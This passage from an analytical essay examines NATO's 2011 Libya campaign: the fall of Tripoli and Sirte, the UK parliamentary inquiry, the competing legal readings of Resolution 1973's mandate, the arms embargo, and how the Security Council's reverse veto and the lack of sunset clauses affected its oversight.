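Legal and diplomatic steps made a settlement with Gaddafi harder still. On 27 June the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest. In July the Contact Group recognized the NTC as Libya's legitimate governing authority. Any settlement that kept him in office would now have required some thirty governments to deal again with a man they no longer recognized as Libya's ruler and whom the Court sought to try.

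### Tripoli and Sirte

Over the summer the rebels' best chances shifted from the east to the west, and Richards recalled that Britain shifted its military effort with them. In August, fighters from the mountains captured Zawiya and cut the coastal road between Tripoli and Tunisia. People in Tripoli rose against the government on 20 August, rebel columns entered the city the next day, and on 23 August they overran Bab al-Aziziya. The capital fell "with surprising ease", according to AINonline's *NATO Airpower Costly But Effective Over Libya* (2011), and Richards too had expected the war to last longer.

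Gaddafi escaped, and the air campaign continued for another ten weeks. This phase is the hardest to reconcile with the purpose the Council had stated. Gaddafi's supporters still held Sirte, the town of Bani Walid and parts of the south. The NTC's fighters surrounded Sirte and fired rockets and artillery into it while civilians were still inside. NATO bombed the city's defenders and left the besiegers alone, although in March the coalition had bombed an army that was attacking a city. NATO maintained that Gaddafi's remaining forces threatened civilians, which may well have been true in places, but the people most obviously in danger in Sirte were under fire from the NTC.

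On 20 October, a convoy of armed vehicles tried to break out of Sirte. NATO aircraft attacked it, and the alliance later said it had not known that Gaddafi was in the convoy. He survived the strike and hid nearby, where NTC fighters captured and killed him. The new authorities wanted NATO to stay until the end of the year, but the Security Council ended the authorization, and NATO ended its operation at 11:59 p.m. on 31 October.

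### Sorties, targets and civilian deaths

NATO counted more than 26,500 sorties (flights by a single aircraft), including more than 9,700 strike sorties. Crews on strike sorties set out to identify and attack targets but did not always drop weapons, so the number of attacks was lower. At its peak, the operation involved about 8,000 troops, over 260 aircraft and 21 ships. NATO claimed to have destroyed more than 5,900 military targets, including over 600 tanks or armoured vehicles and over 400 artillery pieces or rocket launchers.

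These totals cover only the period after the original emergency. The Aviationist notes that they exclude the flights between 19 March and NATO's takeover on 31 March, including the strikes that saved Benghazi.

Roughly two-thirds of NATO's sorties took place from June onwards, well after the three leaders had tied the end of operations to Gaddafi's departure. NATO (2011) had recorded just over 9,000 sorties and 3,400 strike sorties up to 31 May. The count had passed 20,000 by the fall of Tripoli, according to AINonline, so up to a quarter of all sorties came after Gaddafi had lost his capital.

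The final fact sheet has no figure for civilian deaths. The UN's commission of inquiry and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch each sent investigators to places that NATO had bombed, and each documented dozens of civilian deaths. Both examined only a selection of strikes, so neither count is a total. Abdul Jalil was therefore wrong to say, when the mission ended, that the strikes had been so accurate "that civilians were not harmed", a remark quoted in NATO's *We answered the call*. The commission did find that NATO had conducted a highly precise campaign and had tried to avoid harming civilians.

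The documented death toll from the bombing is low for a seven-month campaign. But it is a poor measure of how many lives were lost or saved because of the intervention, since Libyans killed most of the people who died in the war. Judging the campaign by lives requires estimating how many of those people would have died without it.

### The British inquiry

The Foreign Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinizes British foreign policy, took up that question in July 2015. It heard from academics, Richards, and politicians who had been ministers in 2011, including former foreign secretary William Hague and former defence secretary Liam Fox. Cameron, still prime minister, declined to appear. The committee published its report on 14 September 2016, and the government replied on 25 November, according to the inquiry's official page, UK Parliament's *Libya*.

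The committee concluded that British policy had rested on "erroneous assumptions and an incomplete understanding of the evidence". It found that the government had accepted an exaggerated picture of the danger to civilians and had missed the significant presence of Islamists among the rebels. According to the committee, a limited intervention to protect civilians had then drifted into an "opportunist policy of regime change", with no strategy for what would follow. It held Cameron responsible for the lack of a strategy. Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention* quotes these findings alongside the government's response.

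Richards's evidence supports the finding of drift. He said that protecting civilians had "morphed almost ineluctably" into removing Gaddafi, as people came to believe that they could not achieve the first without the second. Regime change had not been part of the initial planning, but he recalled that an increasingly influential group began to argue for it while Benghazi was still in danger. When he asked what would happen if Gaddafi did go, the majority rather ignored him. By April, he said, "we were all focused on regime change". Adam Holloway, one of the MPs questioning him, had visited Benghazi within days of the first strikes, and British officials there had already given him the impression that the aim was to get rid of Gaddafi.

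"Opportunist" is harder to support from this testimony. The word suggests that ministers saw a chance to get rid of an old enemy and took it. Richards described people who had begun with a narrow aim and talked themselves into a wider one, and he insisted that Cameron had taken the decision seriously.

Richards confirmed the criticism about poor information. When he asked at one meeting for more explanation of Libya's tribes, an expert told him that they were "not a factor in this campaign". Richards disagreed and said that more work was needed, but the decision on Benghazi came almost the same day. Britain joined the war before building up its intelligence, which in his view is common in military history.

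In its reply, the government insisted that its objective had been "clear at all times: to protect civilians and to promote stability in Libya". It said British action had "undoubtedly" saved lives, and that attacking military sites had been "entirely appropriate" once Gaddafi's government had failed to carry out a ceasefire. It said its thinking had moved on to regime change only when the regime had "lost all legitimacy" in June 2011. The committee answered that Cameron had been calling for a future without Gaddafi in April (Wired-Gov, *Government 'unwilling' to learn the lessons of Libya interventions*, 2016).

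The committee could have made a stronger point by noting that NATO's foreign ministers, including Britain's, had used the same words about Gaddafi's legitimacy in Berlin on 14 April. The June date is therefore wrong, and the April date Richards gave fits the documents far better. The government also appears to contradict itself in its reply, because it claims that its objective never changed but also explains when its thinking moved on.

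Blunt accepted that a desire to protect civilians had initially driven British policy, but not that ministers had understood where that policy would lead.

### Was Benghazi in danger of a massacre?

The committee's doubts about the original emergency caused more argument than its finding of drift, because they questioned the reason for intervening at all. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015), its first witnesses, George Joffé of King's College London and the analyst Alison Pargeter, both doubted that Gaddafi had been preparing to slaughter civilians. The committee noted that his forces had retaken other towns, including Ajdabiya, without a general massacre. It also noted that in his speech of 17 March, which alarmed foreign governments, he had told the rebels in Benghazi that those who threw away their weapons would be safe.

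Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, has taken this argument furthest. He holds that Gaddafi's troops aimed mainly at fighters, and cites Misrata, where women and children made up only a small share of the recorded wounded even though the army had fought for weeks inside the city. If the army had shelled neighbourhoods indiscriminately, he reasons, more of the wounded would have been women and children. He also argues that the rebels were close to defeat by mid-March and, without outside help, would have lost Benghazi, and with it the war, by the end of the month, about six weeks after the uprising began. The war lasted about thirty-six weeks, so he calculates that the intervention made it six times as long. He estimates that the intervention multiplied the number of deaths at least sevenfold.

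Kuperman's estimate of length assumes that the war would have ended at Benghazi. It might have, but Misrata did not surrender when it was surrounded, and fighters in the western mountains held out too, so a long insurgency against a restored Gaddafi is at least as easy to imagine as a quick peace. His figure for deaths is weaker still, because estimates of the war's actual toll vary enormously and he has to compare one of them with the toll of a hypothetical war. His evidence from Misrata is stronger and suggests that the army did not set out to kill everyone in its path, but it doesn't show what the security services would have done if Benghazi had fallen.

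Defenders of the intervention feared that most. Lawyers for Justice in Libya, a human rights organization, accused the committee of ignoring Gaddafi's record of arbitrary detention, torture and enforced disappearance, and recalled the killing of an estimated 1,270 inmates of Abu Salim prison in 1996. A memorandum to the inquiry, published by the UK Parliament, justified the British decision by citing Gaddafi's continuing violence, his disregard of Resolution 1970 and his preparations to assault Benghazi. The UN commission later found that his forces had committed crimes against humanity in 2011, which also supports the defenders' case.

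Richards believed the danger was real, and still did in 2016. He testified that the intelligence showed Benghazi was about to fall, and that ministers talked a great deal about Srebrenica. In a single hearing he put the number of people at risk at thousands, tens of thousands, 100,000 and hundreds of thousands. He was speaking from memory and nobody had asked him for an estimate, but a range that wide suggests that the government never had an estimate it trusted.

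A government victory in Benghazi would probably have led to something between the two pictures, with heavy fighting followed by arrests, torture and executions of people linked to the uprising, on a scale that nobody can now establish. Governments that had a day or two to decide could reasonably have acted to prevent that. But the threat to Benghazi, however large, can justify only the strikes that removed it, and those were over before the end of March. Kuperman compares the war with no intervention at all, as defenders of the campaign usually do, though they reach the opposite conclusion. Governments also had the option, as in Richards's plan for a pause, of stopping the assault and then bargaining. To justify what they did from April onwards, they needed a further argument, that Libyan civilians could not be safe under Gaddafi, and that argument depended on what would replace him.

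### Libya after Gaddafi

The intervening governments sent no force to keep order after the war. Richards said that the idea had no political backing, that Britain was fully stretched in Afghanistan, and that the job would have taken tens of thousands of troops. Securing the Libyan army's weapons had been a stated British objective, but when Blunt asked what Britain had done about it, Richards could not remember it doing anything. Militias kept their arms, and some of the weapons reached fighters elsewhere in Africa and the Middle East. The committee's 2016 report listed political and economic collapse, fighting between militias and tribes, and the growth of the Islamic State group in North Africa among the results.

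Rival authorities in Tripoli and the east have competed to govern Libya for most of the period since 2014. They fought another civil war in 2019 and 2020, which ended in a ceasefire, and the national elections planned for December 2021 never took place. At the start of 2026 the country still had two governments, one in Tripoli that the UN recognized and one in the east that depended on the military commander Khalifa Haftar.

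## Whether NATO exceeded its mandate

The legal question is whether the campaign's strikes fell within paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973. Libya's collapse after the war does not settle this, since a lawful war can end badly. Any strikes that fell outside that paragraph and did not enforce the no-fly zone had no obvious legal basis, because neither self-defence nor the responsibility to protect could provide one.

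### How lawyers interpret a resolution

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a treaty's words to be given their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. No such convention exists for Security Council resolutions. The main judicial guidance is in the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Kosovo, *Accordance with International Law of the Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010), issued eight months before the vote on Libya. To decide whether Kosovo's declaration was lawful, the judges had to interpret Resolution 1244, the Council's 1999 resolution on the territory.

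The judges held that the Vienna rules may help, but that resolutions differ from treaties. A single body adopts resolutions by vote, after a very different drafting process, and they can bind states that had no part in writing them. An interpreter may therefore also have to study what Council members said when adopting the resolution, other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN organs and affected states. In *From Libya to Syria*, Ahlin quotes this passage and concludes that lawyers should look above all for the Council's purpose and political will.

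The Council's will can be hard to establish. Ahlin cites Michael Wood, who observed in 1998 that non-lawyers often write resolutions in haste and under political pressure, and that most of the negotiating history never becomes public. Council members are therefore better placed than others to argue about what they meant. The German jurist Jochen Frowein preferred to interpret resolutions as a neutral observer would, and thought the members' private intentions could not be decisive. His caution is relevant to Resolution 1973 because its supporters and abstainers had no shared intention about Gaddafi's future.

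When Council members have left a question open, interpreters need a default reading. Erika de Wet, an authority on the Council's powers, would read vague authorizations restrictively, because otherwise states could use force for "potentially limitless objectives". Tladi, who was legal adviser to South Africa's UN mission in 2011 and 2012, reports her argument in *Security Council, the use of force and regime change*. Ahlin's emphasis on purpose supports a broader reading, which would allow whatever achieved the protection the Council wanted.

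No court has chosen between these approaches for Libya, so the states doing the bombing decided for themselves what paragraph 4 allowed. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. It can also give an advisory opinion, but only to a body entitled to ask for one. Its *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010) names the General Assembly and the Security Council as such bodies. The Assembly had asked about Kosovo, but neither asked about Libya. Gaddafi's government had the most obvious reason to complain, but it no longer existed by the autumn, and its successor owed its victory partly to the campaign.

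### The wide reading

Defenders of the campaign make an argument that can be set out in three steps:

1. Paragraph 4 allows any force necessary to protect civilians under threat of attack, including force that removes the threat.
2. In Libya the threat was the government, which had ordered attacks on civilians and would order more for as long as it could.
3. States could therefore use the force necessary to disable the government, even if it fell as a result.

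Williams and Popken (2011), American lawyers who advised the NTC free of charge, make this argument enthusiastically in *Security Council Resolution 1973 on Libya*. They call the resolution a "well-drafted legal blueprint" and stress that the words "under threat of attack" let NATO act before an army reached a town. By contrast, a 1993 resolution on Bosnia had authorized force "in reply to bombardments" of the UN's safe areas, which meant civilians might have to come under fire first.

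Williams and Popken sort NATO's targets into five groups. The most straightforward are troops and artillery near towns. The second group is the means for later attacks, such as ammunition depots and supply lines, and the third is command centres. The fourth is facilities used to incite violence, such as the satellite dishes of Libyan state television, which NATO bombed at the end of July. The fifth is the forces NATO attacked in support of rebel advances. They admit that the threat to civilians becomes less direct down the list, which reaches "the fringes of the mandate", but they accept all five groups.

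Ahlin takes a practical argument for the wide reading from the ethicist Hugh Breakey. A government that risks foreign intervention by massacring its people probably believes it cannot otherwise stay in power, so outsiders who stop the killing, even with great restraint, may bring it down. Ahlin also cites Lars Brozus, a German policy analyst, who thought that a halt after Benghazi would have left people exposed to massive retaliation for weeks, months or even years.

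Paragraph 4 authorised only "necessary" measures to protect civilians. Even if the government was the threat, its fall may not have been the only way to end the danger. Its army might have become too damaged to attack, or might have withdrawn under supervision. The conditions NATO's ministers set in Berlin allowed for such an outcome with Gaddafi still in office. To justify his overthrow under the mandate, NATO's defenders must also claim that civilians would have remained in danger under any settlement that left him in power. That may be true, but it is a factual claim that nobody can establish by interpreting paragraph 4.

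### The narrow reading

In *The Libya intervention (2011)*, Terry, a law professor in Germany, argues that NATO exceeded its mandate. He reads the words "under threat of attack" as allowing each use of force only in response to an actual danger. He thinks the Council named Benghazi because an assault on that city was the kind of danger it had in mind. He adds that the Council did not specify who the attacker had to be, so the mandate also protected civilians who supported Gaddafi.

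Terry also relies on the passages about a ceasefire, dialogue and Libya's sovereignty to conclude that the Council expected the war to end in negotiations with the government. On this view, deciding who should rule Libya was a separate purpose that needed its own authorization.

The Council has granted that sort of authorization before, in Resolution 940 of 1994, which authorized force to restore Haiti's elected government after the military had overthrown it. On 30 March 2011, thirteen days after the Libyan vote, the Council adopted Resolution 1975 on Côte d'Ivoire, which recognized Alassane Ouattara as the winner of a disputed presidential election and called on Laurent Gbagbo to give up power. Tladi notes that this makes Gbagbo's removal by force easier to reconcile with the text than Gaddafi's, but the Council authorized force in Côte d'Ivoire only to protect civilians.

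The Ivorian resolution also counts against Terry's view that the Libyan mandate required an imminent threat. In it, the Council authorized UN peacekeepers to protect civilians "under imminent threat of physical violence", but the word "imminent" does not appear in paragraph 4 of the Libyan resolution. The word is a stock term in peacekeeping mandates, so its absence from a mandate for a coalition may mean little. Still, the mention of Benghazi is weak evidence that the Council intended such a requirement, because it wrote "including Benghazi", and "including" normally introduces an example.

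The drafting history does not settle the matter either. A draft leaked on 16 March would have allowed all necessary measures to protect "civilians and civilian objects" in Libya. Williams and Popken consider the final version much broader. It is broader in covering "civilian populated areas", which includes whole towns. But the final version also added a reference to a threat of attack. That addition may have confirmed that states could act early, as Williams and Popken believe, or it may have narrowed the class of people they could protect.

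### Five acts under the two readings

The disagreement looks different from one act to another.

| Act | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the column at Benghazi | Permitted: the army was about to attack a city the Council had named | Permitted, for the same reason |
| Bombing command sites in Tripoli | Permitted: orders to attack civilians came from there | Permitted only if the site was directing a current or impending attack |
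| Arming rebels | Permitted if the weapons helped to protect threatened civilians | At most, permitted for the defence of a threatened place; on Terry's view, barred by the embargo |
| Supporting rebel offensives against towns loyal to Gaddafi | Permitted if the forces there could still attack civilians | Not permitted unless those forces were threatening civilians |
| Continuing after a ceasefire offer | Permitted until the danger had really ended | Permitted while attacks continued, but states had to give a genuine offer a chance |

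These lawyers agree that the mandate covered the defense of Benghazi. Even Terry, the harshest critic among them, treats the expected assault on the city as exactly the kind of case the Council meant the mandate to cover. He leaves aside the more radical objection that the Council had no right to intervene in an internal conflict at all.

Terry lists the strikes on Gaddafi's headquarters and on the house where his son died among targets with "extremely tenuous links" to any threat. Williams and Popken argue that destroying command centres prevented orders for further attacks. Both positions are too general, because whether a strike fell within the mandate depends on what the building was used for. Misrata was under siege throughout April, and a headquarters directing that siege would have been a proper target even on the narrow reading of the mandate, but a private residence would have been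 one only if someone was directing the war from it.

In June a NATO official argued that Gaddafi was a legitimate target because, as head of the military, he was part of the command structure. The argument is reasonable under the laws of war, which generally allow attacks on an enemy commander. But paragraph 4 also required force to be necessary to protect civilians, and the argument does not show that killing him met that requirement.

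The attacks on the television dishes are harder to defend. NATO said it wanted to stop Gaddafi from using broadcasts to intimidate Libyans and incite violence. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, condemned the bombing. Even if the broadcasts were vicious, they could harm civilians only if someone acted on them, and the resolution did not separately authorize silencing propaganda.

Even Williams and Popken write that helping the rebels take Sirte during their final offensives may have been "legally uncomfortable", though they cite an American general's report that loyalist gunmen were killing and terrorizing residents. They maintain that the phrase "civilian populated areas" allowed NATO to protect everyone in a town, fighters included, as long as one civilian was there. But on that reading, states could equally have protected Gaddafi's soldiers inside Sirte from the NTC. Williams and Popken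 would answer that the Council did not regard the two sides as moral equals, but the Council did not write that distinction into paragraph 4.

Terry goes too far when he says that the intervening states had a duty to protect Gaddafi's supporters. The Council authorized states to use force but did not oblige them to, so NATO did not breach paragraph 4 merely by failing to stop the NTC's shelling of the city. But bombing the defenders during that shelling fell within the mandate only if NATO could show that each group it attacked was itself a danger to civilians, not just loyal to Gaddafi. House of Commons researchers had warned MPs in April 2011 that if the rebels became strong enough to endanger civilians in a government-held town, it was "not clear the coalition would intervene".

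Terry argues that the rebels violated paragraph 1, which demanded a ceasefire, by rejecting Gaddafi's offers without finding out whether he meant them, and that NATO governments acted against the resolution by backing the rejection. He also quotes General Jean-Paul Paloméros, the head of the French air force, as saying in late March that the goal of protecting civilians "has been achieved". That claim did not hold for Misrata, which government forces were still shelling when Gaddafi accepted the African Union's plan on 10 April. The intervening states therefore did not have to stop bombing on the basis of a promise alone.

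The governments did, however, have to consider whether further force was necessary, and a supervised ceasefire might have protected people with much less of it. They could have pressed the NTC to accept a short truce and resumed the strikes if Gaddafi broke it. Britain's foreign secretary, William Hague, instead supported the NTC's rejection of a ceasefire, arguing that Gaddafi had to go first. The critics have a strong case here, because this is one of the few points on which a narrower interpretation of the mandate would clearly have required different conduct.

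### The argument over the arms embargo

Paragraph 9 of Resolution 1970, adopted in February, imposed an arms embargo that also barred military training. The embargo covered the whole country, so it applied to the rebels as well as to Gaddafi. When France acknowledged dropping weapons to the rebels, it relied on the phrase "notwithstanding paragraph 9" in Resolution 1973.

Williams and Popken point out that "notwithstanding" means "despite", and infer that states could arm and train the opposition if this was necessary to protect civilians. The phrase was missing from the leaked draft, so somebody added it deliberately. Among American officials, Hillary Clinton went furthest, saying in March that the new resolution had "amended or overrode the absolute prohibition" on arms. Britain was more cautious and accepted only defensive weapons, in limited circumstances.

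Terry insists that the same words "reconfirmed" the embargo. This cannot be right as a matter of English, because a Council that wanted to keep paragraph 9 fully in force would have had no reason to authorize measures notwithstanding it. The French government's behaviour is better evidence for his view. In late March its foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said that neither resolution provided for arming the rebels and that France favoured a strict interpretation. Three months later French officials were defending the air drops as legal. The House of Commons researchers also thought Resolution 1973 had left the embargo's terms unchanged.

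The phrase therefore created an exception, but possibly a small one. It may have been meant to let intervening forces bring their own equipment into Libya, or to supply people defending a besieged town. Williams and Popken mention commentators who doubted that the Council would have adopted the resolution if members had thought it allowed arming the rebels. Even under the American interpretation, the exception was part of an authorization to protect civilians. France's explanation that civilians in the Nafusa Mountains needed to defend themselves fits that purpose reasonably well, but the later march on Tripoli fits only if overthrowing Gaddafi was itself a form of protection.

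In September 2011 the Council adopted Resolution 2009, which allowed arms to be supplied to the new Libyan authorities for security and disarmament. Williams and Popken argue that this exception was needed even though the embargo already had one, because the earlier one covered only the protection of threatened civilians. Their argument is persuasive, but it also commits them to that limit, and an open-ended right to equip one side in a civil war would have gone well beyond it.

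### Regime change as aim and as consequence

Much of the quarrel is over whether the intervening states wanted to remove Gaddafi and whether their efforts to protect civilians had the effect of removing him. Mehrdad Payandeh, a German international lawyer, thinks regime change may not have been a legitimate goal in itself but could be "a legitimate consequence" of protective measures. Ahlin builds on this and concludes that NATO stayed within the mandate, because the overthrow was a means of protecting people and Libyans were left to decide what came next.

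Payandeh's distinction is sound, but Ahlin stretches it by treating a means as a consequence. If NATO destroys artillery shelling Misrata and the government falls because it has lost its artillery, the fall is a consequence. If NATO sets out to bring down the government because it expects civilians to be safer afterwards, the fall is a means of protecting them, and states have to show that it was needed. Resolution 1973 may allow that in an extreme case, but it does not allow states to assume the need from the start.

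Ahlin looks for support in the 2001 report of the commission that proposed R2P. The commission wrote that overthrowing regimes was not a legitimate objective as such, although disabling a regime's capacity to harm its own people might be essential. This is close to the wide reading, but the report is weak evidence of what the Council agreed. Garwood-Gowers (2013), in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Arab Spring*, writes that governments removed the commission's criteria for military intervention before they adopted R2P in 2005, partly to calm fears that powerful states would use the principle as a pretext for pursuing other goals.

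Ahlin also emphasizes the Council's referral of Libya to the International Criminal Court, arguing that members wanted Gaddafi tried and out of office. But the Council referred a situation without naming a defendant, in a resolution limited to measures short of force. Members could hope that prosecution and sanctions would drive Gaddafi from power and still refuse to authorize military force for that purpose.

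Geir Ulfstein and Hege Føsund Christiansen reach a stricter conclusion in *The Legality of the NATO Bombing in Libya* (2013), on which Terry draws heavily. They hold that overthrowing the government fell outside the mandate. Terry cites them for the point, among others, that the Council had not authorized states to take sides in a civil war. That point needs some qualification, because any attack on Gaddafi's army helped the rebels. A state did not act unlawfully merely because it welcomed this effect or because its leaders wanted Gaddafi gone. For example, a pilot could destroy a tank that was about to fire on a town, even if his government hoped the strike would help bring Gaddafi down.

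Motive matters more where the protective reason for an attack is weak. Cameron, Obama and Sarkozy tied the end of the campaign to Gaddafi's departure in their April 2011 article, and Tladi notes that NATO declared the operation over only after his death. This suggests that the governments would have kept fighting even if his forces had returned to barracks, though it does not make the earlier strikes unlawful. To defend fighting on in that case, they needed the factual claim about life under Gaddafi. Combat support for the NTC after the fall of Tripoli is the hardest to defend, because Gaddafi no longer governed Libya by then and even the argument that his government had to fall could not justify it.

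### Whether the Council accepted NATO's interpretation

Ahlin gives weight to the fact that no member declared at the vote in March that regime change would be outside the mandate, although Britain and Germany had spoken openly of an end to Gaddafi's rule. Tladi's account of Resolution 1970 helps this argument, because it shows that delegations could get a limit on force written into a resolution. The original draft would have authorized "all necessary measures" to get humanitarian agencies back into Libya. A few delegations, against fierce resistance from the sponsors, had the phrase removed and a reference to Article 41 inserted to rule out force. In March, no delegation secured a sentence excluding the removal of the government.

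The states that abstained had asked what the limits on force would be and received no answer. It would be odd to treat their unanswered question as consent. South Africa, whose vote the sponsors needed, voted in favour, but its ambassador rejected unilateral intervention "under the pretext of protecting civilians". That is difficult to read as approval of any action the intervening states might later think useful.

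Opinion inside the UN was divided too. In May 2011 Valerie Amos, its humanitarian chief, told the Council that the mandate had to be interpreted exclusively as one to protect civilians. By Ahlin's count, more governments supported the operation than opposed it in that debate, though mostly in general terms. South Africa, Brazil and China warned against regime change. In December Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that NATO had stayed within Resolution 1973 and that Libyans themselves had changed their government. Under the Kosovo guidance, the practice of UN organs is relevant, so his opinion has some weight. But he has no power to interpret a resolution on the Council's behalf, and his account leaves out how much the rebels depended on foreign aircraft, weapons and advisers.

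Tladi takes a different approach from the other lawyers. He expressly declines to judge whether the operation was lawful, but argues that the Council acquiesced in it. Its members discussed the campaign repeatedly, and the Council as a body never expressed concern. By his count, nine members, the number needed to adopt a resolution, still supported the campaign after South Africa turned critical. Once Gaddafi had fallen, the Council eased the sanctions and ended the authorization without criticizing NATO. Tladi concludes that, by acquiescing, the Council adopted the bombing states' interpretation of the mandate as its own.

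This argument explains how NATO's interpretation could acquire legal effect without a vote, but it gives too much weight to the Council's silence. The United States, Britain and France could each have vetoed a resolution criticizing the campaign, so the absence of one is poor evidence that the other members agreed with them. If silence counts as agreement, a permanent member that takes part in an authorized war can choose its own interpretation of the mandate and then veto any resolution rejecting it.

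## Why the Council could not narrow or end the mandate

Three of the states doing the bombing could also use their vetoes to keep the mandate in force. Resolution 1973 had no end date, so its permission to use force would last until the Council voted to withdraw it.

### The reverse veto

David Caron, an American international lawyer, described this problem in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy. He called it the "reverse veto", because a permanent member can use its veto to stop the Council from ending a measure as well as from starting one. Galbraith's *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015) explains how the reverse veto works and builds on Caron's proposals for avoiding it.

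The UN Charter has no rule on how a resolution ends. Caron concluded that resolutions do not lapse on their own. Unless the drafters included an expiry date or some other way to end a resolution, the Council has to adopt a second one to end the first. That is a substantive decision, so it needs nine votes and no veto. Any permanent member can therefore keep the first resolution in force by voting against the second.

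The United States, Britain and France were all fighting in Libya, and any one of them could have vetoed a resolution ordering them to stop, even if the other fourteen Council members had voted for it. Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to end the campaign, because a veto only blocks a new resolution and the campaign did not need one. Narrowing the mandate, for example by forbidding air support for rebel offensives or requiring a pause while mediators tested a ceasefire offer, would also have required a new resolution, which any of the three could also have vetoed.

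The Council never voted on such a draft during the campaign, and the critics might have lost even without a veto. By Tladi's count, nine members still supported the operation after South Africa had turned against it, which left at most six votes for stopping it. So the reverse veto probably did not block an actual majority in 2011. But because three governments could defeat any draft, the critics had little reason to build a majority.

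Council members had seen the same thing happen over Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used its reverse veto to stop the Council from easing sanctions on Iraq. It also kept the resolutions from that war in place, and in 2003 it cited them as a legal basis for invading. Galbraith presumes in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (2015) that the Council would have ended the original authorization of force before 2003 if the text had provided an easier way to do so.

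### If the mandate had lasted 90 days

The simplest remedy is a sunset clause, under which the authorization lapses on a set date unless the Council renews it. With a 90-day limit, the authorization of force would have expired on 15 June 2011 without a renewal. At that point Gaddafi still held Tripoli, which fell about ten weeks later, and NATO had yet to fly most of its sorties.

The Council met the African Union's mediators that day. Mauritania's foreign minister, speaking for them, said they fully supported Resolutions 1970 and 1973 but complained that others had pushed the African Union aside in a conflict that affected it most. He again proposed the African Union's ceasefire plan. Council members could listen and do nothing, because the bombing would continue either way. If the mandate had been about to expire, its supporters would have needed a new resolution, and the mediators' complaint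 would have been much harder to ignore.

The nine supporters Tladi counted would have been just enough to renew the mandate, but either Russia or China alone could have ended it by vetoing the renewal.

Russia and China would probably have bargained before vetoing a renewal in June. A veto would have removed the legal basis for foreign forces to protect people in rebel-held towns, and Russia and China would have taken the blame for any attack that followed. In exchange for letting the renewal pass, they could have asked for a serious attempt at a ceasefire, limits on helping rebel offensives, or fuller reporting. Another 90 days would have taken the mandate to 13 September, after the fall of Tripoli but before the end of the fighting in Sirte. The Council would then have had to decide openly whether NATO should go on bombing the defenders of a city besieged by the NTC.

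This assumes that the intervening governments would have obeyed the deadline. Rice had told the Council in March that the United States would not act without its authorization, so an expired mandate would have mattered in Washington. But by June the Western leaders had publicly committed to continuing the operation while Gaddafi held power. Galbraith notes that the United States and some other permanent members read the law on the use of force permissively and may rely on consent, self-defence or humanitarian intervention instead of a resolution. A sunset clause would have deprived the intervening governments of their best legal argument, but they could have continued the air campaign by recognizing the NTC as Libya's government sooner and claiming its consent.

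### The cost of a deadline

A target that knows the end date knows how long it has to hold out. If Gaddafi had expected the air strikes to stop in mid-June, he could have hidden his heavy weapons, urged his commanders to stay loyal until then, and concentrated on winning a Russian or Chinese veto. Officers thinking of defecting might have decided to wait. People in Misrata, which his army was besieging, would have suffered much of the harm from such a delay.

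A government that expects the Council to renew a mandate gains little from knowing when it expires. Gaddafi, though, would have had reason to hope it would lapse, because two permanent members had already abstained and were unhappy with the campaign. The open-ended mandate gave him a different reason to keep fighting, since Western leaders had tied the end of operations to his departure.

A deadline would also have changed how the intervening states and the rebels behaved. Galbraith warns that states whose authority would expire in sixty days might sharply increase their use of force to finish in time. In Libya, that could have meant heavier bombing of Tripoli in May and early June, and probably more civilian deaths. The NTC might have taken ceasefire offers more seriously if it had known that it could lose its air support.

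A renewable time limit still seems better than none for a mandate this loosely worded, though 90 days may have been too short for a war that had reached a stalemate. Much of the benefit would have come from making the intervening governments explain, at a fixed date, what they were now trying to achieve.

### Letting members end a mandate early

Besides time limits, Caron suggested that the Council could write into a resolution a special voting procedure allowing a large majority of the fifteen members to end the resolution, with no veto. When he tried the idea on a lawyer at a permanent member's mission, the response was "quick and dismissive".

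The Council adopted a related device in July 2015, in Resolution 2231 on the nuclear agreement with Iran. The resolution lifted earlier UN sanctions, but any state in the agreement could complain that another was significantly failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to continue the relief. One permanent member could therefore bring them back by vetoing that resolution.

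Galbraith calls this kind of clause a "trigger termination". The drafters have to choose who can use it, on what grounds, and how long the resolution stays in force afterwards. For example, Resolution 1973 could have let any two permanent members end the authorization on thirty days' notice if they believed that states were using force for purposes other than protecting civilians. Russia and China could then have given notice together at any point in the campaign. Gaddafi would have had no fixed date to wait for, but he would have had a strong reason to court both governments.

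The Western powers would have found such a clause hard to accept, since it would have let Russia and China end their campaign. Galbraith expects governments that want to use force to resist a clause that is so easy to invoke, and to prefer one that requires a large majority. By Tladi's count, however, the critics of the Libyan campaign never had even a simple majority, so they could not have used a clause that required a large one. It might still have affected how NATO fought, because NATO governments would have had to pay attention to the members whose votes could end the mandate.

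### What the Council could see

The Council met often on Libya. The United Nations' *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council, 2010-2011*, an official record of how the Council works, counts 24 meetings on the country over the two years. On 24 March, a week after the vote, the Secretary-General told members that American and European strikes had effectively established the no-fly zone, and that there was no evidence of the ceasefire the Libyan authorities kept claiming. His envoy, Khatib, briefed the Council after visiting Libya, and on 3 May reported that both sides were ready for a ceasefire, but on different conditions. He had pressed them to combine it with an end to all sieges, a withdrawal of military forces from the cities, access for aid and the release of detainees.

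The monthly report that the Council heard on 31 May described continued fighting, a deeply troubling human rights situation, and two sides far from agreeing even to begin negotiations. It also covered aid and plans for peacebuilding after the war. In late July, UN officials were still promoting a ceasefire linked to a political transition and blamed posturing on both sides for the lack of progress.

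These briefings, as the United Nations summarizes them, gave members a reasonable picture of the war and the failing mediation, but no assessment of whether particular strikes had been necessary to protect civilians. Members needed that assessment to supervise the mandate. The states' notifications to the Secretary-General also did not need his approval.

The Council supervised the sanctions more closely than the air campaign. A committee of its members, chaired by Portugal's ambassador, kept the lists of people and companies under sanctions and handled governments' messages about frozen assets and the arms embargo. A panel of experts travelled to several countries in Europe and planned visits to Africa to gather information. The Council created no similar body to examine the air campaign.

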